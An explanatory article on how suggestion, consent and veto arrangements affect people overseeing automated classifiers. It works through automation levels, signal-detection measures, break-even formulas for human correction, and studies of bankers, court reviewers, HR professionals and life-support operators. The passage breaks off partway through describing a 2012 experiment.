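# How suggestion, consent and veto arrangements affect people who oversee automated classifiers

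## What are suggestion, consent and veto arrangements?

An automated classifier assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. A screening program sorts regions of a mammogram into suspicious and normal, a military system labels vehicles as friend or foe, and a content filter marks posts as allowed or forbidden. All of them make mistakes, so the organisations that run them usually give a person, called the operator, some power over the result. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of interface design, defines human oversight broadly, as supervision of the system by at least one person who typically has the authority to influence its operation or effects.

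The operator's power can take three forms. In a suggestion arrangement, the classifier proposes a category, and the operator makes the decision and carries it out. In a consent arrangement, the classifier's decision takes effect only if the operator approves it. In a veto arrangement, the decision takes effect unless the operator stops it, usually within a set time. Much of this vocabulary comes from research on undersea vehicles and aircraft cockpits, and different fields have since given the same arrangement different names.

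### One bag, three arrangements

For example, an airport scanner examines X-ray images of cabin bags and marks one bag as dangerous because of a dense rectangular shape next to some wires. A security officer sits at the screen.

Under a suggestion arrangement, the officer sees the image, a frame around the shape and the word "dangerous". The bag moves only when the officer presses "search" or "release". Until then, it stays where it is and the queue grows.

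Under a consent arrangement, the officer sees the same image and frame, but the screen now shows a prompt to confirm a search. If the officer confirms with a single press, the machinery pushes the bag onto the search belt. The officer can also refuse. If the officer does nothing, the bag stays where it is, as before.

Under a veto arrangement, the screen shows that the bag will go to search in ten seconds unless the officer presses a stop button. The bag therefore goes to search whether the officer agrees, is looking at a phone or has left the room, and a log of the belt's movements would not show which of these happened.

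Under a veto arrangement, the harm done by the officer's silence depends on which category the classifier wrongly assigns. If it marks a harmless bag as dangerous, the passenger loses a few minutes, but if it marks a bag with a knife in it as clear, the knife gets onto the aircraft. An airport could mix the arrangements, for example by releasing "clear" bags automatically unless an officer objects and requiring an officer's consent before every search.

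Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, built suggestion, consent and veto arrangements into a simulated reconnaissance mission. Four drones photographed possible targets, and a participant had to make sure each was correctly labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral. In the "advice" version, the participant saw a message such as "Maverick thinks this is a FRIENDLY", then picked a label from a menu and confirmed it. In the "consent" version, the menu already showed the drone's choice, which the participant confirmed or changed. In the "veto" version, the software labelled the target, confirmed the label and moved the event to a tab of solved cases, where the participant could open it and change the label.

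The consent version required just one fewer menu selection than the advice version, and participants in both had to open every event. The change from consent to veto was larger, because participants could then finish the mission without opening any.

### The ten-level scale

Suggestion, consent and veto arrangements are usually placed on a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. *Human control of AI systems* describes the scale as still widely adopted, and Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) reproduce it in full in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it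 gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

Suggestion, consent and veto are levels 4, 5 and 6. The same 2005 report matches level 5 to "management by consent" and level 6 to "management by exception", two terms with a history in aviation. In an example of management by consent, the flight computer on the Airbus A320 of the late 1980s would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enabled it. A flight computer that flies an entire stored route unless the pilots change it is managed by exception.

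| Arrangement | Level | Other names | Loop term | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | 4 | advice, decision support | in the loop | no decision |
| Consent | 5 | management by consent | in the loop | the classifier's decision has no effect |
| Veto | 6 | management by exception | on the loop | the classifier's decision takes effect |

Researchers do not always use these names for the same levels. Rebensky and colleagues place veto at level 7 in their table because the software entered the label first and the participant could change it only afterwards. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell used a level 6 veto. Their operators supervised four simulated armed drones, and a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing so that the operator could cancel it.

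The difference between those two designs matters most when an action is irreversible. A late correction cannot undo a missile launch. A wrong label on a map, however, does little harm until someone acts on it. The reconnaissance participants chose a convoy route only at the end of the mission, so a late correction could still affect their choice.

### In the loop and on the loop

Much recent writing replaces the ten levels with terms for where a person stands relative to a "loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats as standard the usage in which a person "in the loop" approves each decision and a person "on the loop" monitors and intervenes on exceptions. A person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Under these definitions, consent arrangements put the person in the loop, and veto arrangements put the person on the loop. Suggestion arrangements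 also put the person in the loop, since no decision exists until the person makes one.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a sharper test, based on whether the process can produce an effective decision without the person. If it cannot, the person is in the loop. If the process produces a decision by default and the person can only prevent, modify or override it, the person is on the loop. They compare an approval requirement to a gate and a veto window to a switch. Baum and Laux argue that the operator's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale, although that step looks like any other increase in machine authority.

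Under Baum and Laux's test, a mandatory sign-off stays in the loop however routine it becomes, so an officer who confirms hundreds of bags an hour without looking at any of them still counts as a gate. An operator who watches closely all day but never uses their veto has made no causal difference to any single decision, although they would have stopped a bad one. The test describes only a person's position, and Baum and Laux acknowledge that it doesn't establish whether the person has the time, information and authority to use that position effectively.

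The answer also depends on which process one means. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks routes that the driver may override, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The same driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. For emergency braking, the driver can at most adjust the settings beforehand.

Other authors use the loop terms differently. Baum and Laux complain that computer scientists apply "in the loop" both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. The confusion is partly historical. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three lineages: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions;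 and machine learning, where the person's responses are used for further training. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to a system's whole life, from requirements and design to governance.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the loop metaphor does more harm than good. A robot's control circuit is a loop because sensor readings travel one way and commands travel back. A decision about a loan or a bag usually has no return path, and the phrase "human in the loop" can make a system sound safe while hiding what the person does. They have a point, and someone reading an experiment will learn more from what happens when the operator does nothing than from the loop term in the title.

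### Four stages of the work

The ten-level scale treats the machine's share of the work as one quantity, but a machine can do nearly all the work at one point in a task and none at the next. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* summarises the model as four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can set the automation of each stage anywhere from low to high. The degree of automation is how much of the work across all four stages the machine does.

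At the airport, gathering information means producing the X-ray image, perhaps from a second angle. Analysis means finding the dense shape and computing how closely it resembles a threat. Choosing means deciding whether to search or release the bag, and acting means moving it. The classifier does the analysis in all three arrangements. Under suggestion, the officer chooses and acts. Under consent, the machine makes a provisional choice and moves the bag once the officer approves it. Under veto, the machine chooses and acts, and the officer can only interrupt.

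When an airport switches from suggestion to consent, its officers start approving the classifier's choice and also stop operating the belt. If they then catch more or fewer errors, the comparison alone isn't enough to tell which of the two changes was responsible.

Cummings and Mitchell gave their operators four versions of a scheduling display, which they place roughly at levels 1, 2, 4 and 6. None of the versions worked by consent. In the level 4 version, the software searched the timetable for periods when several drones would need attention together and recommended moving a target's time slot, while the operator armed and fired the weapons by hand. In the level 6 version, the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this, and it made no such recommendations about the timetable. Because one version advised on planning and the other automated execution, we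 can learn little about suggestion versus veto as such by comparing them.

Cummings and Mitchell make a related criticism of earlier drone studies, which assigned one level of automation to the whole system even though flying, navigating and managing the mission are nested tasks that a designer can automate separately. In their own study, they held the automation of flying and navigation constant and varied only the support for managing the mission. Rebensky and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the arrangement, since their participants dealt with the same kind of label in every version, but the versions also differed in how many clicks a label took.

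### Hits, misses and false alarms

To tell whether an operator improves on a classifier, one has to count each kind of correct and incorrect judgement separately. The standard terms for these come from signal detection theory, a way of analysing yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty. Suppose the scanner examines 1,000 bags, 20 of which are dangerous.

| | Marked "dangerous" | Marked "clear" |
|---|---|---|
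| Dangerous bags (20) | 18 hits | 2 misses |
| Harmless bags (980) | 49 false alarms | 931 correct rejections |

A hit is a dangerous bag that the scanner marks, and a miss is a dangerous bag that it passes. A false alarm is a harmless bag that it marks. The hit rate here is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and the false alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. The scanner classifies 949 of the 1,000 bags correctly, but a scanner that passed every bag would classify 980 correctly. Only 18 of the 67 marked bags, about 27%, are dangerous, so most of the marked bags an officer opens will be harmless.

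Two separate properties produce these counts. Sensitivity is how well the scanner tells dangerous bags from harmless ones. The response threshold is how much evidence it needs before it marks a bag. A common measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For this scanner, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.05) is about −1.64, so d′ is about 2.9. A scanner that guessed would have a d′ of zero. (Medical papers often use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, a different quantity.)

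If an engineer lowers the threshold until the false alarm rate reaches 15% and changes nothing else, d′ stays the same and the hit rate rises to about 97%. The scanner then catches an average of 19 of the 20 dangerous bags and raises 147 false alarms instead of 49. It misses fewer dangerous bags and flags more safe ones, but it is no better at telling the two apart.

Operators have a sensitivity and a threshold as well, and an arrangement could change either. If officers send more bags to search whenever the word "dangerous" appears, regardless of what the image shows, their threshold has moved. If the frame around the dense shape helps them recognise a battery, their sensitivity has risen. Both changes can increase the number of dangerous bags officers catch, so telling them apart also requires counting false alarms.

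### Automation bias and its errors

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence and one's own weighing of it. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan define it by how the operator thinks. In their account, it occurs when a decision maker does not look for information that contradicts the computer's solution, or disregards it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi define it by the result, which is that people accept suggestions even when these are wrong. An officer who carefully examines a blurred image, compares it with a second angle and still agrees with a wrong label shows bias only under the second definition. Under the first, an officer who never looks at the images shows bias on every bag, including the great majority that the scanner gets right.

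That careless officer skips verification, which means checking an output against other available evidence before accepting it. Skipping it can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong output, as when the scanner marks a harmless bag and the officer sends it to be searched even though the image plainly shows a hairdryer. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the scanner fails to detect a knife and the officer lets the bag through.

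In Rebensky and colleagues' mission, the drones missed two of 26 targets and mislabelled two of the 24 they found. A participant who did not correct a wrong label made a commission error. A participant who relied on the drones to find every target, and so overlooked a missed one that was visible on the camera feeds, made an omission error. The type of error can depend on what the display shows. An officer who passes the knife makes a commission error if the airport's scanner displayed "clear", because the officer followed a wrong output, but an omission error if the scanner displayed nothing.

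Over-reliance and under-reliance describe how an operator uses a classifier's outputs. Over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs that the operator could have caught. If a bag contains a knife that is invisible in every image a security officer can call up, passing the bag is an equipment failure rather than over-reliance. Under-reliance is rejecting correct outputs.

Over-reliance can't be measured by how often operators agree with the machine. In the reconnaissance mission, the drones label 22 of 24 targets correctly, so a careful participant should usually agree with them. Three hypothetical participants illustrate the problem. Anna accepts every label, so she agrees with the drones 100% of the time and gets 22 labels right. Ben corrects both mistakes and changes nothing else, so he agrees 92% of the time and gets all 24 right. Carla overlooks both mistakes and changes two correct labels,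 so she also agrees 92% of the time but gets only 20 right. Ben and Carla have the same agreement rate, although his labels are the most accurate of the three and hers are the least.

The three differ in how they handled the two wrong labels and the 22 right ones. Ben made two helpful reversals, which turned wrong outputs into right decisions, while Carla made two harmful reversals, which turned right outputs into wrong decisions. A study of reliance therefore needs at least two figures: the share of wrong outputs that operators accept and the share of right outputs that they reject.

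The share of wrong labels that people accept is hard to estimate when the classifier is good, because there are few wrong labels to count. With two wrong labels in a mission, a participant can accept only none, half or all of them. Rebensky and colleagues analysed 41 participants, which gives 82 chances to correct a wrong label in each arrangement. Accepting a wrong label also does not prove that the label caused the mistake, because the participant might have misjudged the same photograph without help. To find out, researchers also need to know how people label such photographs without a classifier.

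## Does a human check make a classifier's decisions more accurate?

A human check makes a classifier's decisions more accurate if the operator corrects more mistakes than they introduce. That depends on how many mistakes the classifier makes, and on how often the operator corrects wrong outputs and overrides correct ones.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a classifier is right with probability a. The operator turns a wrong output into a right decision with probability h, and a right output into a wrong decision with probability f. The final decision can then be right in two ways. Either the classifier was right and the operator left its output alone, which has probability a(1 − f), or the classifier was wrong and the operator corrected it, which has probability (1 − a)h. Adding the two gives:

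joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

Without the operator, accuracy would be a. The difference is what the check adds or takes away:

gain = (1 − a)h − af

The first term is the rate of helpful reversals and the second is the rate of harmful ones. The gain is positive only if

h/f > a/(1 − a)

An operator's reversals make the decisions more accurate only if the probability of reversing a wrong output, divided by the probability of reversing a right one, is greater than the odds that the classifier is right. At 90% accuracy those odds are 9 to 1, so the operator has to be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one.

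Suppose an operator reverses half of a classifier's wrong outputs (h = 0.5) and one in 20 of its right ones (f = 0.05), so the ratio h/f is 10. In 1,000 cases, a 90% accurate classifier gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The operator corrects 50 errors and reverses 45 right outputs, so 905 decisions are right and accuracy rises to 90.5%. A 95% accurate classifier makes only 50 errors in 1,000 cases. The same operator corrects 25 of them but reverses an average of 47.5 right outputs, so accuracy falls to 92.75%.

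| Classifier's accuracy | Odds that it is right | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 100 | 40 | 86% |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 25 | 47.5 | 92.75% |
| 99% | 99 | 5 | 49.5 | 94.55% |

This operator's check stops improving accuracy once the classifier is right about 91% of the time. Even with a perfect classifier, joint accuracy could not exceed 95%, because the operator would still change one correct output in 20 to a wrong one.

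The operator could do better by intervening less. In signal detection theory, h is the operator's hit rate for detecting wrong outputs and f is the false alarm rate. Rates of 0.5 and 0.05 correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.64. If the operator keeps that sensitivity but demands stronger evidence before intervening, so that f drops to 0.01, h drops to about 0.25. With the 95% classifier, the operator now corrects about 12 errors and spoils about 10 right outputs in every 1,000 decisions, and joint accuracy is 95.3%. The check again improves accuracy, but a gain of about three correct decisions per 1,000 may not justify an operator's salary.

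In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by oversight researchers, illustrates the difficulty with a medical program that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, overseen by doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. It raises the question of how often the doctors could tell the program's right outputs from its wrong ones. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the program's, and a doctor overrides the program whenever they disagree. The doctors then override 80% of the program's wrong outputs (h = 0.8) and 20% of its right ones (f = 0.2), so the ratio of h to f is 4, when it needs to exceed 9 to improve on the program's accuracy. Joint accuracy is 80%, the same as the doctors would achieve without the program. An operator who overrides at every disagreement improves accuracy only if they are more accurate than the classifier. A less accurate operator can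 still help, but has to know which disagreements to act on.

Few studies have measured h and f. *EduPanel* (2026) studied an AI judge that rates teaching videos, and had experts review ratings that included planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, a ratio of 4.4. If they had overturned every rating they disagreed with, and replaced each error with the right rating, their check would have improved a judge that was right up to about 81% of the time and harmed a better one. But the experts did not always act on the errors they recognised. They revised their own ratings in 21% of instances where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

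The table also keeps h fixed as the classifier improves, which is probably too optimistic. As *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues, higher accuracy makes the remaining errors rarer, and human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI gets more accurate. A better classifier may therefore raise the ratio an operator needs and lower the h they achieve.

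Some models of human review leave out reviewer error. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers always produce the correct label, so h is 1 and f is 0. This simplification is deliberate, because reviewer error would have obscured the other effects under study, but it means that a check can never make decisions less accurate in the model.

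When there are more than two categories, an operator can also replace one wrong label with another. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), in which AI models review another model's answers, calls this a miscorrection. It doesn't count towards h, because the decision is still wrong.

### Unequal costs and unexamined cases

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad. If a helpful reversal saves an amount G on average and a harmful one costs an amount L, the check pays for itself when

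h/f > a/(1 − a) × L/G

With the 95% accurate classifier, the operator corrected 25 errors but wrongly reversed 47.5 correct outputs. The check is still worthwhile if the benefit of each correction is more than 1.9 times the harm of each wrong reversal.

When some errors are more serious than others, a human check can be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy, or harmful even if it raises accuracy, and both can happen in the same system. The airport scanner from the earlier example marked 67 of 1,000 bags as dangerous, 18 of them correctly, and passed 933 as clear, two of which were dangerous. Suppose officers check both groups with h = 0.5 and f = 0.05. Checking the clear bags lowers accuracy, because on average officers find one of the two dangerous bags but send about 47 harmless ones to search. Checking the marked bags raises accuracy, because on average they spare 24 or 25 harmless bags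 a search and release about one dangerous bag (0.9).

If letting a dangerous bag through is as bad as 100 needless searches, checking the clear bags is worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy. It prevents harm worth 100 searches and adds only 47 needless ones. Checking the marked bags isn't worthwhile, because it saves about 25 searches but does harm worth 90.

Under a veto arrangement, the operator may not look at every case. If the operator examines a random fraction p of the cases and lets the rest take effect, the unexamined ones keep the classifier's accuracy, so

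joint accuracy = a + p[(1 − a)h − af]

If the operator examines only a share p of the cases, the gain or loss in accuracy is multiplied by p. An operator who examines a fifth of the cases adds 0.1 percentage points to the accuracy of the 90% classifier instead of 0.5, and takes 0.45 points from the 95% classifier instead of 2.25. Under a consent arrangement, an officer who confirms some bags without looking at them reduces the gain or loss in the same way. The formula assumes that the examined cases are a random sample, and an operator who picks out the doubtful ones can gain more.

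### Better than the person, worse than the machine

These formulas measure the gain against the classifier working alone. Many experiments instead compare an assisted person with an unassisted one, which can give the opposite result. For example, if an operator who would reach 80% accuracy alone reaches 92.75% with a 95% accurate classifier, the combined accuracy is 12.75 points higher than the operator's alone but 2.25 points lower than the classifier's alone. A hospital that wants to help its doctors read scans needs the first figure, while one deciding whether doctors should check its existing classifier needs the second.

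*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be averaged. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In tasks where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the tasks most like overseeing a classifier, the second comparison gave a g of −0.27.

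The average combines opposite results. When people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an earlier experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
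|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks, so for a human check to improve accuracy in either one, the share of the AI's errors that participants corrected had to be more than about 2.7 times the share of its right answers that they overturned. The bird participants raised accuracy from 73% to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they never overturned a right answer. The hotel participants must have overturned more than 5% of its right answers, even if they corrected no errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. This hypothesis fits the results, but the meta-analysis did not test how participants decided.

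In the worked example, joint accuracy rises from 90.5% to 92.75% when the classifier improves from 90% to 95%, even though the operator now makes the decisions less accurate than the classifier's alone. Wilson and colleagues infer from the split that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, which is too strong a conclusion. For joint accuracy to fall below its old level, the rate at which the operator reverses wrong outputs (h) would have to drop from 0.5 to below 0.05, with the rate for right outputs (f) unchanged. The operator would then be reversing wrong outputs less often than right ones.

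In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The results therefore apply to suggestion arrangements and are weak evidence about consent or veto. They also vary widely, and nearly 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better performer reflects differences between the experiments rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor predictor of the result at any particular hospital or airport.

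Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second result rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments also measured the AI by itself. When the researchers excluded outlying experiments, this effect shrank to −0.20.

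It is impressive that the pattern persists across two largely separate sets of studies. But the older analysis is more relevant to overseen classifiers, because the newer one excludes simple predictive models and shallow classifiers and includes writing and other creative work.

### When people could adjust a forecast

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, directly compared decisions with and without human adjustment. Their 292 participants used nine facts about each American high-school student to predict how the student had ranked in a national mathematics test. The task only loosely resembles classification because the answer was a percentile rather than a category.

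For each block of five students, participants chose whether to receive recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers selected the recommendations so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles. In one group, the recommendation automatically became the participant's answer, while in the other it was pre-filled and the participant could submit or change it.

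The unadjusted recommendations missed the true rank by an average of 17.4 percentiles. When participants could adjust them, the average error was 18.0, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Because the comparison is with the recommendation alone, it is direct evidence on whether adding a person helps, although it pools recommendations from the model with those from other people.

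The participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not rubber-stamping. But they were slightly less likely to change a recommendation that was off by at least 26 percentiles (60%) than a more accurate one (64%), and when they did change a badly wrong one, they moved it less (9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3). Intervening less often when the machine is badly wrong roughly corresponds to a ratio of h to f below 1, and an overseer with such a ratio cannot make a reasonably accurate machine's decisions more accurate.

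The participants saw the same nine facts as the model, received no feedback on their accuracy, and were mostly not experts in American schooling (the experiment took place in Switzerland). An operator with extra information, such as a doctor who can examine the patient, might do much better. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that expertise could matter, but they cite earlier research suggesting that experts may rely less on good recommendations than their participants did.

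When the recommendation was final, participants chose the statistical model over the other person 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points, and they reported more confidence in their forecasts (48 against 41 on a 100-point scale). However, the option to adjust made the forecasts slightly less accurate.

### Two studies with no clear loss

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on about a million personal loans to predict which borrowers would default. It was right 73% of the time on loans not used in its training. Twenty-seven experienced bankers at a large German savings bank each judged ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk assessment. The bankers made the final decision on whether to advise customers to invest, and could earn a bonus for correct advice.

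The bankers' final advice was 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's advice alone, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice. However, the experiment included only 27 bankers, so it could easily have missed a modest loss or a small gain.

The bankers' final advice differed from the AI's on 30% of the 270 loan judgements, or about 81 times. Since the advice was either to invest or not to invest, each change either corrected a wrong recommendation or reversed a correct one. A net loss of 3 percentage points in accuracy means the bankers corrected roughly 36 wrong recommendations and reversed roughly 45 correct ones.

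In the second stage, the researchers gave investment advice to customers who visited the bank's branches. Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker working with AI than when it came from AI alone. A follow-up online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement increased emotional trust, but found no evidence that people expected the advice to be better. The added trust did not harm the bank's customers, because the advice was mostly sound and following it left them better off. The In-Mind article warns of the opposite case, in which a doctor's approval makes patients trust a program's diagnoses more without making the diagnoses more accurate.

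The most encouraging result comes from a study of debt-collection cases in Los Angeles, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). A default judgment lets the claimant win because the defendant has not responded, so the court must find defects in the paperwork without anyone arguing the other side. Court staff have about four minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that marks each of seven legal requirements as satisfied or not satisfied and links each finding to the relevant passage in the files. This is a suggestion arrangement because the assistant provides a classification and the reviewer makes the decision.

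Sixty-six law students were randomly assigned to review cases with or without the assistant. Students who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. These headline figures show that the assistant helped the students, but not whether students using it were more accurate than the assistant alone.

Worledge and colleagues also measured the assistant by itself:

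| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

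The assistant outperformed unassisted students on every requirement. Students using the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although the differences were not statistically significant. Based on the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis, they should have done worse than the assistant alone. Assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong findings on requirements that unassisted students had judged correctly.

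The citations are a plausible reason for the good result. A student who doubted a date could check the cited page, which is much easier than deciding whether a hotel review sounds fake. The study did not test the assistant without citations, so it cannot show how much they contributed.

Accuracy is also a crude measure here because defects were rare. Only six of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defective chain of ownership. A reviewer who approved every case unread would have scored 97% on that requirement, more than the students, the assistant or the two together. Students caught half of those six defects with or without the assistant, which helped only by reducing false rejections. When students checked whether the request was consistent with the complaint, the assistant raised the share of defects they caught from 61% to 94%, but overall accuracy barely changed. The accuracy figure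 therefore greatly understates the benefit to defendants who might otherwise pay more than the claimant was entitled to.

### Do overseers correct discriminatory outputs?

Lawmakers often want a human check to prevent unfair decisions as well as inaccurate ones. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), mainly researchers at the European Commission, tested whether it prevents unfair ones in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and one group of participants worked without AI.

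The researchers first had 528 people add up numbers for pay and play a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. They then trained two kinds of AI to predict who would add well or repay the money. The "generic" version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" version left out gender and nationality. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. The researchers warned those who had the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

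The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but bias by nationality remained because the professionals' own preferences still influenced their choices. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women instead, and Italian applicants also fared worse.

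The overseers failed to stop the discrimination even though they followed the AI only loosely. When it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. The overseers earned no more than the group without AI, and using the AI changed whom they discriminated against.

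The incentives may explain part of this, because the professionals earned more for picking better performers and nothing extra for being fair. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A bank that rewarded fair decisions, or told its staff exactly what to look for, might get a different result. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in its summary of the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

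### Policies that rely on a human check

Governments have nevertheless made human checks a central safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that a person keeps discretion over the decision, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

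Green argues that the evidence supports none of the three approaches. An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve each output without reading it, which corresponds to setting p close to zero in the veto formula. People given discretion to override an algorithm often reject accurate recommendations and accept inaccurate ones. Policies of "meaningful" involvement require operators to understand the algorithm and avoid depending on it, and Green doubts that people can reliably do this.

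Green mentions a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a program that predicts the risk that a child will have to be removed from home. An evaluation found that the staff overrode many of the program's errors. Human checks evidently can work, but Green argues that governments assume they work without testing whether they do. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, has since given a similar warning in a report on human oversight. It says that adding a person to the process does not by itself ensure better outcomes (EDPS 2025).

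Green proposes that an agency be required to justify in writing its use of an algorithm and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. For a classifier, useful evidence would include its accuracy on the agency's own cases, the share of its wrong outputs that staff correct, and the share of its right outputs that they wrongly change.

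## Do operators catch more errors when the classifier must wait for consent?

Requiring consent probably doesn't help operators catch more errors, although few experiments have tested this directly. Operators who must consent can in principle take as long as they like to look for a mistake. In the closest test, however, they confirmed the machine's outputs faster than operators who received only a suggestion, and they followed a wrong output about as often. The experiment was small enough to miss a large difference in either direction.

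### A life-support system with one wrong diagnosis

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system ran by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An alarm then came on, and the student had to identify which of nine possible faults had occurred and order the matching repair. The repair took 60 seconds, during which the oxygen or cabin pressure had to be kept within its limits. The task is supervisory control, but its central step is classification, because every fault belongs to one of a fixed set of types.

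The researchers randomly divided the students into four groups of 14. The manual group worked without help. In the diagnosis group, software displayed the name of the fault, and the student planned and carried out the response. In the recommendation group, the software also listed the necessary actions, which the student carried out by hand. The consent group saw the same diagnosis and list, but once the student confirmed them, the software carried out the actions. The diagnosis and recommendation groups worked under suggestion arrangements, and the consent group worked at level 5 of the ten-level scale.

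Students could verify a diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and history graphs, which each showed their reading for ten seconds. The simplest faults required two readings, and moderately complex ones required three or four. For the most complex faults, two readings left two possible diagnoses, and to tell them apart the student had to intervene in the system twice and watch how it responded.

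The experiment had five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked manually in the first and last blocks. In the middle three blocks, the software helped the three aided groups and diagnosed all 18 faults correctly. The fourth block ended with an extra fault, which the software misdiagnosed. The researchers had told the students that the software was highly reliable but not perfect, and had explicitly warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

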